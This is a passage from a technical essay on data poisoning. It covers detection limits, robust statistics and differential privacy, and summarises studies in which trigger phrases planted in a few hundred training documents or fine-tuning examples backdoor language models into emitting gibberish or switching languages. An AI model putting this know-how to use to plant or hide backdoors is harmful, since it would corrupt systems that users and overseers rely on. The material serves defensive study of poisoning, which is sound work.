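A platform can still compute a median without knowing α, but it can't easily put a margin of error on the result. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied normal data with a standard deviation of 1. If α is known, the shortest reliable interval for the centre has a length of order

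1/√n + α

If the platform knows only that α is at most 5 percent, the order becomes

1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/α))

For a million uncontaminated records, the first formula gives 0.001 and the second about 0.27, ignoring constants. The second value is larger only because the platform cannot rule out a group.

Restricting what the group can do doesn't remove the problem. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) assume that altered records have shifted averages but the same random noise as honest ones. Confidence intervals are still longer when α is unknown. If the amount of noise is also unknown, their length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or about 0.18 standard deviations for a million records.

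### Planted patterns and natural features

The calculations above assume that honest data are normally distributed, but nobody has a comparable description of ordinary photographs or text. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a planted pattern is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it isn't clear that a filter should flag them. A filter that did might also remove genuine photographs of cats in hats.

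Similar patterns also occur in unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet data classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. The tennis ball would count as a planted signal by most definitions, although nobody planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the group. They find four such assumptions in existing work, often unstated:

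| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and unaltered records separate in the model's features | Spectral signatures and similar filters | The group adapts to the filter |
| The signal has a certain form, such as a small size | Methods that search for the signal itself | The signal is a natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Altered records don't improve accuracy on ordinary ones | A 2021 method called inverse self-paced learning | The altered records have correct labels |
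| The patterns a model needs appear in more records than the group controls | Models that vote | Many useful patterns are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the signal is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) measure how strongly the model favours the given label on records with the feature, when exactly k training records have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such record:

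s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful signal must be strong for some k, because the model doesn't respond to it when k is 0 and does when all the altered records are present. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would itself be a more effective signal, and there would be no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the model, but it doesn't help a platform find out whether people coordinated, because the strongest feature might be a natural one, such as the tennis ball.

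To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of the data and estimated how much each record improves the model's output on every other record. Records with the signal reinforce one another, so the goal is to find the set whose records have the largest total effect on one another. If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, this set consists of exactly the altered records. An exact search would take too long, so they ran many approximate searches, ranked records by how often each appeared in the results, and usually discarded the top 10 percent.

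They tested the method in eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1.5 to 10 percent of the images altered. Without a defence, the models classified between 11 and 76 percent of marked test images correctly. After filtering and retraining, the figure was 83 to 85 percent in every experiment, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on marked images in six experiments, but got only 71 percent of them right in another.

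In one experiment the new assumption initially failed. So many images were altered that half of them were enough to produce the full effect. Adding one more made no difference, so the signal appeared to have almost no strength. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images they had altered, but a platform wouldn't know which images were altered.

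### The no-free-lunch theorem

A better test would not remove the need for assumptions. Pichler and colleagues prove that no test can work against every possible group, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem.

The setting favours the platform, which knows the base distribution exactly and only has to decide whether the dataset contains altered records. The group's distribution H must also be at a distance of at least 1 − β from the base distribution, where β can be very small. If there are infinitely many possible records, for every test there is some base distribution and some group against which the test does no better than guessing.

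The proof resembles the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. Let F give equal probability to K possible records. The group picks a secret list of M = βK of them at random and submits only records from the list. These records could give the group away by repeating, but when n is much smaller than √M, repeats are very unlikely. Without repeats, and without knowledge of the list, altered records look exactly like fresh draws from F. For at least one possible list, the average of the test's two error rates must be at least

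½ exp(−n²/(M − n))

With a million records and a list of 10¹⁵, this is 0.4995, while guessing gives 0.5.

The result also gives a minimum size for a dataset on which a universal test could work. Pichler and colleagues calculated it for several well-known datasets, with β = 0.001 and an average error rate of 10 percent:

| Type of data | Records required, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10 |
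| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

Verified clean examples don't change these figures, because the bound already applies to a platform that knows F exactly.

Pichler and colleagues also describe conditions under which detection is possible, such as when records can take very few values. Suppose each record is a rating from one to five stars, and honest people give one star 20 percent of the time while the group always gives one star. Their formula guarantees an average error below 10 percent once the group has about 9,500 of a million records. The formula overstates the group size needed, since chance moves the number of one-star ratings by only about 400, but a group of 100 would still go unnoticed.

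Detection is also possible if the group submits only records that honest people never submit, or if the possible pairs of F and H are restricted enough for a platform to learn from clean examples what counts as abnormal. With enough examples, the platform can detect the group's records almost as well as if it knew both distributions.

The theorem is less discouraging than the table makes it look. It applies even if the altered records don't affect the model, and a group drawing from an enormous list of unrelated records would probably have little effect on it. A planted signal has to recur, and many filters look for that repetition. But Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test these filters. Almost all studies use only models that contain a backdoor, so they don't measure how often the filter raises a false alarm on a clean model.

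### Spare capacity in the model

A platform that can't identify the altered records might try to train a model that those records can't affect. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that a group can plant a signal if and only if the model type's memorisation capacity, for the inputs the group can create, is at least one. This capacity is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

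If a linear classifier has 1,000 features but ordinary data vary in only 900 of them, the weights on the other 100 don't affect how it classifies ordinary inputs. The capacity is therefore at least 100, and a group can hide a signal in those features. If ordinary inputs instead fill a convex region without gaps, any change to a linear boundary inside that region misclassifies some of them, so the capacity is zero.

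Manoj and Blum also prove that two tasks, filtering and robust learning, are nearly equivalent. Filtering means removing enough altered records that the platform can train a model that no permitted signal can fool. Robust learning means producing such a model by any method. A method for either task yields a method for the other, but turning a robust learner into a filter requires a learner that can tolerate twice the share of altered records. Intuitively, a platform with a robust model can discard the records whose labels contradict the model's predictions.

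A platform can limit a group's influence on a median without finding the altered records. For planted signals in Manoj and Blum's setting, however, avoiding the filtering problem doesn't make the task easier. The setting rests on the strong assumptions that some available model classifies all ordinary data correctly and that the platform knows every kind of alteration the group might make. The filter also doesn't have to catch every altered record.

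Large neural networks have a capacity far above zero. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) notes that standard methods can fit more than 90 percent of the ImageNet training images even when all the labels are random. A platform could use a smaller model or discourage memorisation during training, but he argues that models need to be able to memorise to be accurate.

### Rare but genuine records

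Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. In a long-tailed dataset, many of these are rare but together make up a substantial part of the data. A model may be unable to classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example of it.

Suppose the platform has exactly one record of some kind. It may come from a subpopulation that makes up about one millionth of the population, so learning it will help with future inputs. Or it may be an outlier that will practically never recur. One record isn't enough to distinguish these cases. To avoid missing the useful records, the model has to memorise the useless ones too, including some with wrong labels.

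Feldman considers 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the records are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a model that doesn't fit these single records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

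Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of models on random subsets of the data and measured how much more often a model gave an image its assigned label when that image was in the training set. For about 32 percent of ImageNet images, inclusion raised this probability by at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. The images the models had to memorise were therefore somewhat more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images, about 2.6 percent of the test set, for which a single training image made a large difference.

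The theoretical results may not generalise to more typical datasets, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

If Feldman is right, a filter that removes unusual records harms people who never coordinated with anyone. Limiting each record's influence can do similar harm. Feldman cites a 2017 study in which differentially private training reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. Other studies he cites found that such losses are larger for groups with less data in the training set.

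A platform can be more confident that the sunscreen reviews represent something recurrent because there are 100 of them, which also makes them more useful to learn from if they are genuine. If the platform removes them and the allergy is real, the model loses information about a problem that affects one reviewer in 10,000.

### What a platform can assume

In practice, platforms usually know something about their data beyond the records themselves. One option is a trusted reference sample, a set of records that the platform has verified as unaltered. It provides an estimate of F, and with it a lower limit on the group's size. By a result set out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023), the largest share of the data that could have come from F is the smallest value of

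P(S)/F(S)

over all sets S of possible records, where P is the distribution of the platform's data.

The unusual phrase introduced at the start normally appears in 50 records per million and now appears in 150. If S is the set of records without the phrase, the ratio of its observed share to its share under F is 0.99985/0.99995, or about 0.9999. At least 0.0001 of the data, about 100 records per million, must therefore have come from somewhere other than F.

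A reference sample can also help with identification. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 verified images from each class. It approximates each training image's features by a weighted average of the features of the verified images in its class and keeps the remainder. It then looks for classes in which many remainders point in the same direction. In tests of 12 kinds of alteration on three image datasets, the method found more than 99.5 percent of altered images on average and flagged between 0.2 and 2 percent of unaltered ones. It flagged nothing in completely unaltered datasets.

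Besides relying on the reference sample, the method assumes that the group targets a single class, since it flags records only in classes whose shared direction is much stronger than in other classes. When Yang and colleagues removed this step, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47 and 63 percent, because chance patterns in ordinary classes looked like shared alterations. Even at the original rates, finding a group of 100 in a million records would mean flagging 2,000 to 20,000 honest ones.

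Reference samples can fail if they contain altered records. *SAGE* cites a study in which five defences failed when less than 1 percent of the supposedly clean sample was altered. In the same study, 48 professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of the altered images that had correct labels. *SAGE* proposes a method that also uses known altered records. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of alteration, the method found at least 480 of the 500 altered images and discarded less than 2 percent of the data.

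For a group of 100 records in a million, a more likely problem is that the sample is too small. A random sample of 1,000 records has only about a 10 percent chance of containing any of the group, so it is probably clean. But the chance is the same if the sunscreen reviewers have an allergy. Either way, the reviews probably won't resemble anything in the sample. The sample also cannot establish how common the unusual phrase is, because finding no examples among 1,000 records is compatible with a frequency as high as 3,000 per million.

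Known provenance can provide a much larger reference. If some records come from a source that the group couldn't have reached, such as the platform's own staff or equipment, the platform can use them without inspecting each one. But the source may differ from the general population for innocent reasons. Paid testers may use sunscreen differently from customers and have fewer allergies. A source can also change hands. *SAGE* describes earlier research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of two web-scale image collections by buying expired domains that the collections still linked to. The group in the running example has the same share. Information about who submitted each record is another kind of provenance, and it may distinguish two worlds whose records look identical.

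Earlier data are usually the easiest reference to obtain and often the largest. They can show how common a rare phrase or complaint used to be, and a sudden increase gives the platform a reason to investigate. This comparison assumes that honest behaviour hasn't changed and that the group wasn't already active when the platform collected the earlier data. If the manufacturer adds a new ingredient to the sunscreen in March, 100 complaints of a rash in April may be accurate reports of a new problem.

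## Does influence depend on a group's share of the data or on its number of records?

A hundred reviews that complain of a rash barely affect the statistics of a platform with a million reviews. In normally distributed data, 100 records in a million can move the median by at most a tenth of its standard error. But according to the theory of planted signals, those 100 records can be enough to control a model's answer.

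The two results concern different quantities. The median rating of all the reviews summarises a million records, but the platform may also want the median for reviews that mention a rash. If the group wrote 100 of the 110 such reviews, it controls that median. A model that predicts ratings from text does something similar for every phrase, because its prediction for an input depends mostly on the training records that resemble it.

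The group's success barely affects the model's average accuracy. If 10 in a million ordinary inputs contain the signal, getting all 10 wrong lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. A guarantee about average accuracy can therefore hold even when the group succeeds completely.

### The local share

Let ξ again be the fraction of honest records that already carry the signal, and suppose that every altered record carries it. Altered records make up a fraction α of the training set. Honest records make up the other 1 − α, so those with the signal make up (1 − α)ξ. The group's local share is therefore

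α / (α + (1 − α)ξ)

With α = 0.01 percent and ξ = 0.001 percent, this gives the 91 percent mentioned earlier. That is above the highest possible breakdown point of one half, so the group can break any robust estimate computed from the records with the signal. Clipping gradients doesn't solve the problem, because few honest records counteract the group's effect on the parameters that respond to the signal, and the small steps add up.

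| Honest records with the signal, per million | Local share of 100 altered records in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The group has a local majority when α is greater than about ξ. It needs less than a majority if the honest records with the signal don't all have the same label. Suppose that among those records, the share with the most common rival label exceeds the share with the group's label by Δ. An optimal classifier then predicts the group's label once the group's local share exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ), which is one half for Δ = 1 and one sixth for Δ = 0.2.

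The local share is k/(k + h), where k is the number of altered records and h is the number of honest records with the signal. The size of the dataset affects this share only through h. Suppose the platform grows from one million records to 100 million while the group's altered records stay at 100. If 10 in every million honest records carry the signal, h rises from 10 to 1,000 and the local share falls from 91 to 9 percent. To keep its local share, the group would have to grow as fast as the platform, so its influence depends on its share of the data. But if honest people never produce the signal, h stays at zero and the local share stays at 100 percent, so only the number of altered records can matter.

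### Aims that concern common inputs

A group that wants to change a model's answers to common inputs supplies only a small minority of the data on those inputs, so its influence depends on its share. The simplest such aim is to make the model worse in general. The loss on honest data is flat to first order at the parameters that fit that data best. Altering a share α of the records moves the parameters by an amount proportional to α, so the loss on honest data rises only in proportion to α². For α = 0.0001, the increase is a constant times 0.00000001.

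Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proved this for losses that vary smoothly, but found a different pattern in real language models. They corrupted a fraction of the training text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity on unaltered text rose roughly as a power of α, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time.

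Their proposed explanation is that rare, extreme records carry useful information. Limiting these records during training loses some of that information, but admitting them gives altered records more influence. In a simplified model of this trade-off, the damage grows as a power of α, with an exponent that depends on the amount of data per parameter. With one plausible setting for how common extreme records are, the damage grows as α^(4/3) when data are plentiful and as α^(3/5) when they are not. At α = 0.0001, these are about 0.000005 and 0.004, ignoring constant factors. The second is far worse than the smooth theory implies, but in both cases the damage shrinks as honest data dilute the altered records.

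A group may also want to promote a brand that honest people already discuss. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed text favouring one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, into the training data of five language models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The text contained no special signal. They then checked which brand the models favoured in 20 new pairs of sentences.

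At any given share of altered text between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, the shift in preference was roughly the same in models of all sizes. The largest model had trained on about 20 times as much altered text as the smallest, so its preference should have shifted more if the amount alone decided the outcome. The comparison isn't conclusive, because model size changed along with the amount of text. Further training on unaltered conversations weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent.

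### When honest records are the minority

If the group holds 91 percent of the relevant records, a platform may still be able to narrow down the possible answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) introduced list-decodable learning for this purpose. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

Suppose each of the 110 records with the signal contains a number, and the 10 honest numbers lie close together. The platform doesn't know which records are honest, but it assumes that at least 10 are. It can look for separate clusters of at least 10 records and report the centre of each. There can be at most 11 such clusters, and one of the centres must be close to the honest answer. The group can bring the number of clusters to 11 by dividing its 100 records into ten clusters of 10, each as tight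 as the honest one. The platform then can't tell from the 110 records alone which cluster is honest.

If a fraction γ of the records are honest, the list needs about 1/γ answers. When γ is above one half, only one cluster can contain a majority, so one answer is enough, as in ordinary robust statistics. Searching for clusters directly becomes impractical when the data have many coordinates, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed an efficient algorithm. If the honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, one answer on the list lies within about σ/√γ of the truth, up to a logarithmic factor. For γ = 1/11, σ/√γ is about 3.3σ.

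Choosing a candidate from the list requires outside information. The same paper proposes using a small set of verified records. This set only has to distinguish the candidates, so it can be much smaller than one used to learn directly. But the verified records have to be relevant, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing an honest record with the signal. A platform that already suspects the rash reviews can contact some of the reviewers or have the sunscreen tested, but it can't do that for every rare phrase in a million records.

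### Experiments on count and share

Until 2025, most studies of altered training data for language models reported the altered records as a share of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the number of altered documents. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

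The altered documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered the attack successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

With 100 documents the models didn't learn the behaviour. With 250 or 500, models of every size did, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The share of the text that 250 documents took up varied by a factor of more than 20:

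| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also learned the behaviour after training on similar numbers of altered documents. The local share explains why the amount of other text mattered so little: the trigger phrase almost never appeared in ordinary text, so adding more of it added almost no competing examples. An optimal classifier would have needed only one altered document, but real training adjusts the parameters gradually, so the number required depends on how many adjustments it takes to learn the pattern.

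Souly and colleagues found the same when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger phrase was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of altered data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended on the number of altered examples. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model then made fewer separate adjustments in response.

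Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task, took fewer examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages more than 80 percent of the time from 50 to 90 altered examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total. According to a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results, the number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would add only about 5 to the number required, and going on to a million would add about 2 more. They caution that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

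For the group in the running example, the two rules can give opposite predictions. Its share of 0.01 percent is about 60 times the share that was enough to affect the largest model, but its 100 records are fewer than the 250 that worked. The group would probably be too small to plant even the gibberish behaviour if the platform trains a language model from scratch, but 100 records may be enough if it fine-tunes an existing model.

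The experiments covered only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the effects didn't always last. Continued training on unaltered text gradually weakened the language switch. Corrective examples showed the model answering German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of them greatly reduced the switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviours would survive the full process that turns a language model into an assistant.

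### Later results

Work from 2026 supports the view that count matters, but the number of altered records required varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of altered and unaltered examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. A more complex behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 altered examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 altered documents produced another complex behaviour in only 1.4 percent of tests after full training, but this result doesn't separate count from share because it comes from a single run on a corpus of fixed size.

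Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer an explanation based on how networks learn. They ask how strong a signal must be for a group with share α to succeed, where the strength A is how far the signal shifts an input away from ordinary inputs. A linear model gives the signal a weight proportional to αA, and the signal shifts an input by A, so the total effect is proportional to αA². A network that learns its own features can develop a detector that responds to the square of the shift. The detector's weight is proportional to αA² and its response to A², so the total effect is proportional to αA⁴.

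To keep the effect constant as the group's share α falls, the signal strength A must grow as α^(−1/2) in the linear model, but only as α^(−1/4) in the network. If a platform grows a hundredfold while the group stays the same size, the signal must become 10 times stronger in the linear model and about 3 times stronger in the network. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays almost unchanged in both. Experiments on three image datasets matched the two exponents, though with shares of 1 percent or more. The effect still depends on share in this theory, so dilution offers some protection, but it is weak.

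Sometimes dilution makes altered data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to them. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael's ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

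Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the altered examples, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so the training data don't show which of the two goes with German. Training tends to attribute German to the request, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't contain it. The added lists contain the request without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. If n_p is the number of altered examples and n_c the number of unaltered ones, the fraction of the trait that appears in reply to Michael is

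1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The value q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the unaltered examples resemble the altered ones, and a and c describe how strongly training resists change. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 altered examples alone give 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching unaltered examples raises this to 76 percent. With 100 altered examples, the result can't exceed about 6 percent, however much unaltered data the platform adds. The model in the experiments also needed about 500 altered examples when there were 100,000 unaltered ones.

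The same share of altered data can therefore work in a large dataset but not in a small one. A platform that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone might wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. Share still matters in some cases, however. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on models trained from human preferences, in which altered data had to make up about 5 percent of the total to work on every kind of request.

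### How the training method changes the number required

Hardt and colleagues' success bound assumes that the model is nearly optimal, however it was trained. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training method can greatly change how large a group must be to succeed. The paper studies distributionally robust optimisation, which platforms use to make a model work well for minorities. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while this method minimises the loss on whichever part of the data the model handles worst. Despite its name, it does nearly the opposite of robust statistics, because it gives poorly fitting records more weight instead of less.

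If altered records receive w times the weight of other records, the group's effective share is

α_eff = αw / (αw + 1 − α)

With w = 20, a share of 0.0001 becomes about 0.002, as if the group had 2,000 records in a million. The local share doesn't increase if honest records with the signal get the same extra weight, so Ben-Dov and colleagues add a correction for this to the success bound. But some methods train a first model and then give more weight to the records it gets wrong. Honest records with the signal may fit what that model learned from the rest of the data, while altered records contradict it. Five altered records with a weight of 20 would then count as 100, and their local share against ten honest records would be 91 percent.

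In tests on artificial data and images, small groups had more success against these methods than against ordinary training, and large groups had less. Other versions of the method change the weights repeatedly and use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. Their results depended heavily on how much of the validation set the group controlled, so a platform that uses them has good reason to keep user submissions out of that set.

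Ben-Dov and colleagues also examined stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. It favours simple patterns and may ignore complicated ones that an optimal classifier would use. They found that a group can exploit this to do better than it could against an optimal classifier. Training settings also affect how many records a group needs. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, reducing the size of each training step by a factor of 16 raised the number of altered examples required for 80 percent success from 20 to 90.

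### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Its original purpose is to keep anyone from learning from a model whether a particular person's record was in the data, but the same limit restricts what a group can achieve. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be any set of possible models. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

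P(training on D gives a model in A) ≤ e^B × P(training on D′ gives a model in A)

B is the privacy budget, which most papers write as ε. A smaller budget means stronger protection.

The guarantee extends to groups. Changing one record at a time can turn an honest dataset into one with k altered records. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^B, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kB). This limit, a property called group privacy, depends on the number of altered records, not their share of the data. Suppose a model trained without the group's records has a 1 percent chance of giving the group's chosen answer to some input. The table shows the highest possible chance when those records are included.

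| Privacy budget (B) | 1 altered record | 10 altered records | 100 altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

The cap weakens exponentially as the group grows, so a useful guarantee against 100 records requires a budget of about 0.01. Practical training methods also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails, and that probability grows with the group too.

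Differentially private training can protect a model much better than its formal guarantee implies. In *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues planted a signal in the MNIST digits. Under ordinary training, a group needed about 0.1 percent of the images, or roughly 60, for almost complete success. Differentially private training with privacy budgets of 1, 3 and 10 raised this critical mass, and smaller budgets raised it more, even though none of these budgets guarantees any protection against 60 records. In a separate test on photographs of birds, a form of distributionally robust optimisation lowered the critical mass, in line with Ben-Dov and colleagues' results.

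A rough calculation shows why private training helps more than its guarantee implies. Suppose the platform goes through its million records ten times in batches of 1,000, which takes 10,000 steps. At each step it clips each record's gradient to length C and adds noise that is typically of size C in any one direction. The noise from different steps partly cancels, so the total is about √10,000 × C, or 100C. Each altered record is used in ten steps, so it can contribute at most 10C. Ten altered records can therefore only match the noise and might well fail, but 100 can exceed it tenfold and could still succeed.

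Stronger protection reduces accuracy, mostly on rare inputs. Suppose the platform averages ratings that have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One record can change the average of n ratings by at most 1/n, and a standard method adds noise of typical size 1/(nB). With B = 0.01 and a million ratings, the typical noise is 0.0001. For the average of the 110 reviews that mention a rash, it is about 0.9, which is almost the whole range of possible values.

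This drawback is unavoidable because the guarantee applies to honest records too. If 100 coordinated reviews can't noticeably change what the model learns about a sunscreen, neither can 100 accurate reports from people with an allergy. A larger platform can reduce the problem if it receives more honest reports of the same reaction. With 11,000 reviews that mention a rash, the noise in their average would fall to about 0.009, and the budget of 0.01 would still limit the influence of any 100 of them.

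## What happens when training records are not independent

Honest reports of a rash dilute a group's influence only if different people wrote them from their own experience. If most of those 11,000 reviews copy a single viral post, they are evidence of only one rash. The guarantees for medians and sparse mixtures both assume that records are independent, and real training data violate this assumption in several ways.

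### Copies, templates and common sources

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found the same 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages used to train language models. Although the creators of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, near-copies still made up 3 percent of the collection, compared with 14 percent of a collection of news articles and 0.4 percent of English Wikipedia. One group of near-copies in C4 contained 250,933 pages. Many near-copies came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates.

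Newer corpora contain far more duplication before cleaning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, states that 67 percent of the 38.7 billion web pages left after basic filtering were surplus exact copies. Near-copies made up 23 percent of the remainder, and removing both kinds left 9.7 billion pages, a quarter of the starting number. The copies arose because crawlers revisited pages, sites copied one another, and many pages carried the same standard text. French web data shrank by a similar proportion in *Gaperon* (2025), from 3.5 trillion tokens to 822 billion. Curated collections can contain much less duplication. Removing near-copies from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, cut only 0.225 percent of its text.

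Records that nobody copied may still share a source. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic material, half the text from ordinary web pages comes from 37 hosts. Many people also write with the same few AI models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 percent by August 2026. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes controlled studies in which people who used a language model wrote more similar essays and stories. A hundred oddly similar reviews may therefore come from strangers who used the same writing assistant.

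People also respond to the same events and to one another, so their words cluster. According to *Beyond word frequency* (2009), a word's frequency in a small sample can depend heavily on where in the text the sample was drawn. This happens within single documents too. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) explains that if a topical word has probability p of appearing once in a text, the probability that it appears twice is about p/2, rather than the p² that independence would imply. For p = 0.001, p/2 is 500 times p².

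### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have long had to deal with this problem, because people in the same household or classroom tend to give similar answers. Suppose each source supplies m records, and let ρ be the correlation between two records from the same source. Clustering then multiplies the variance of an average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same person. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative.

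If the platform's million records come from 1,000 sources with 1,000 records each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101. The million records carry about as much information as 9,900 independent ones, and the standard error is ten times as large. A group now needs about 10,000 records instead of 1,000 to move the median by one standard error, and the group of 100 can move it by only a hundredth of a standard error.

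A coordinated group moves the median by the same distance whether or not the records are independent. Dependence makes the median less precise, so the shift is smaller relative to the standard error, but this doesn't protect the platform. If the platform wrongly assumes independence, its median will typically differ from the true value by ten times the standard error it calculated, and it may blame a coordinated group for what is really a difference between sources.

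The appropriate ρ depends on what the platform is estimating. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) shows that for a median or any other cutoff, ρ must measure how strongly records from the same source tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. If the values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1, the same-side correlation at the median is (2/π)·arcsin(0.1), or about 0.064. The design effect is then 65, and the group needs about 8,000 records. The same-side correlation can also exceed the correlation between values. Noonan constructs pairs of records whose values are uncorrelated, yet clustering raises the variance at the 90th percentile by 44 percent. A dataset therefore has no single effective sample size. In one document collection, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

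Sources of very different sizes can make matters much worse. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the average source size as a reasonable substitute for m, but Noonan's formula uses

(sum of the squared source sizes) / (sum of the source sizes)

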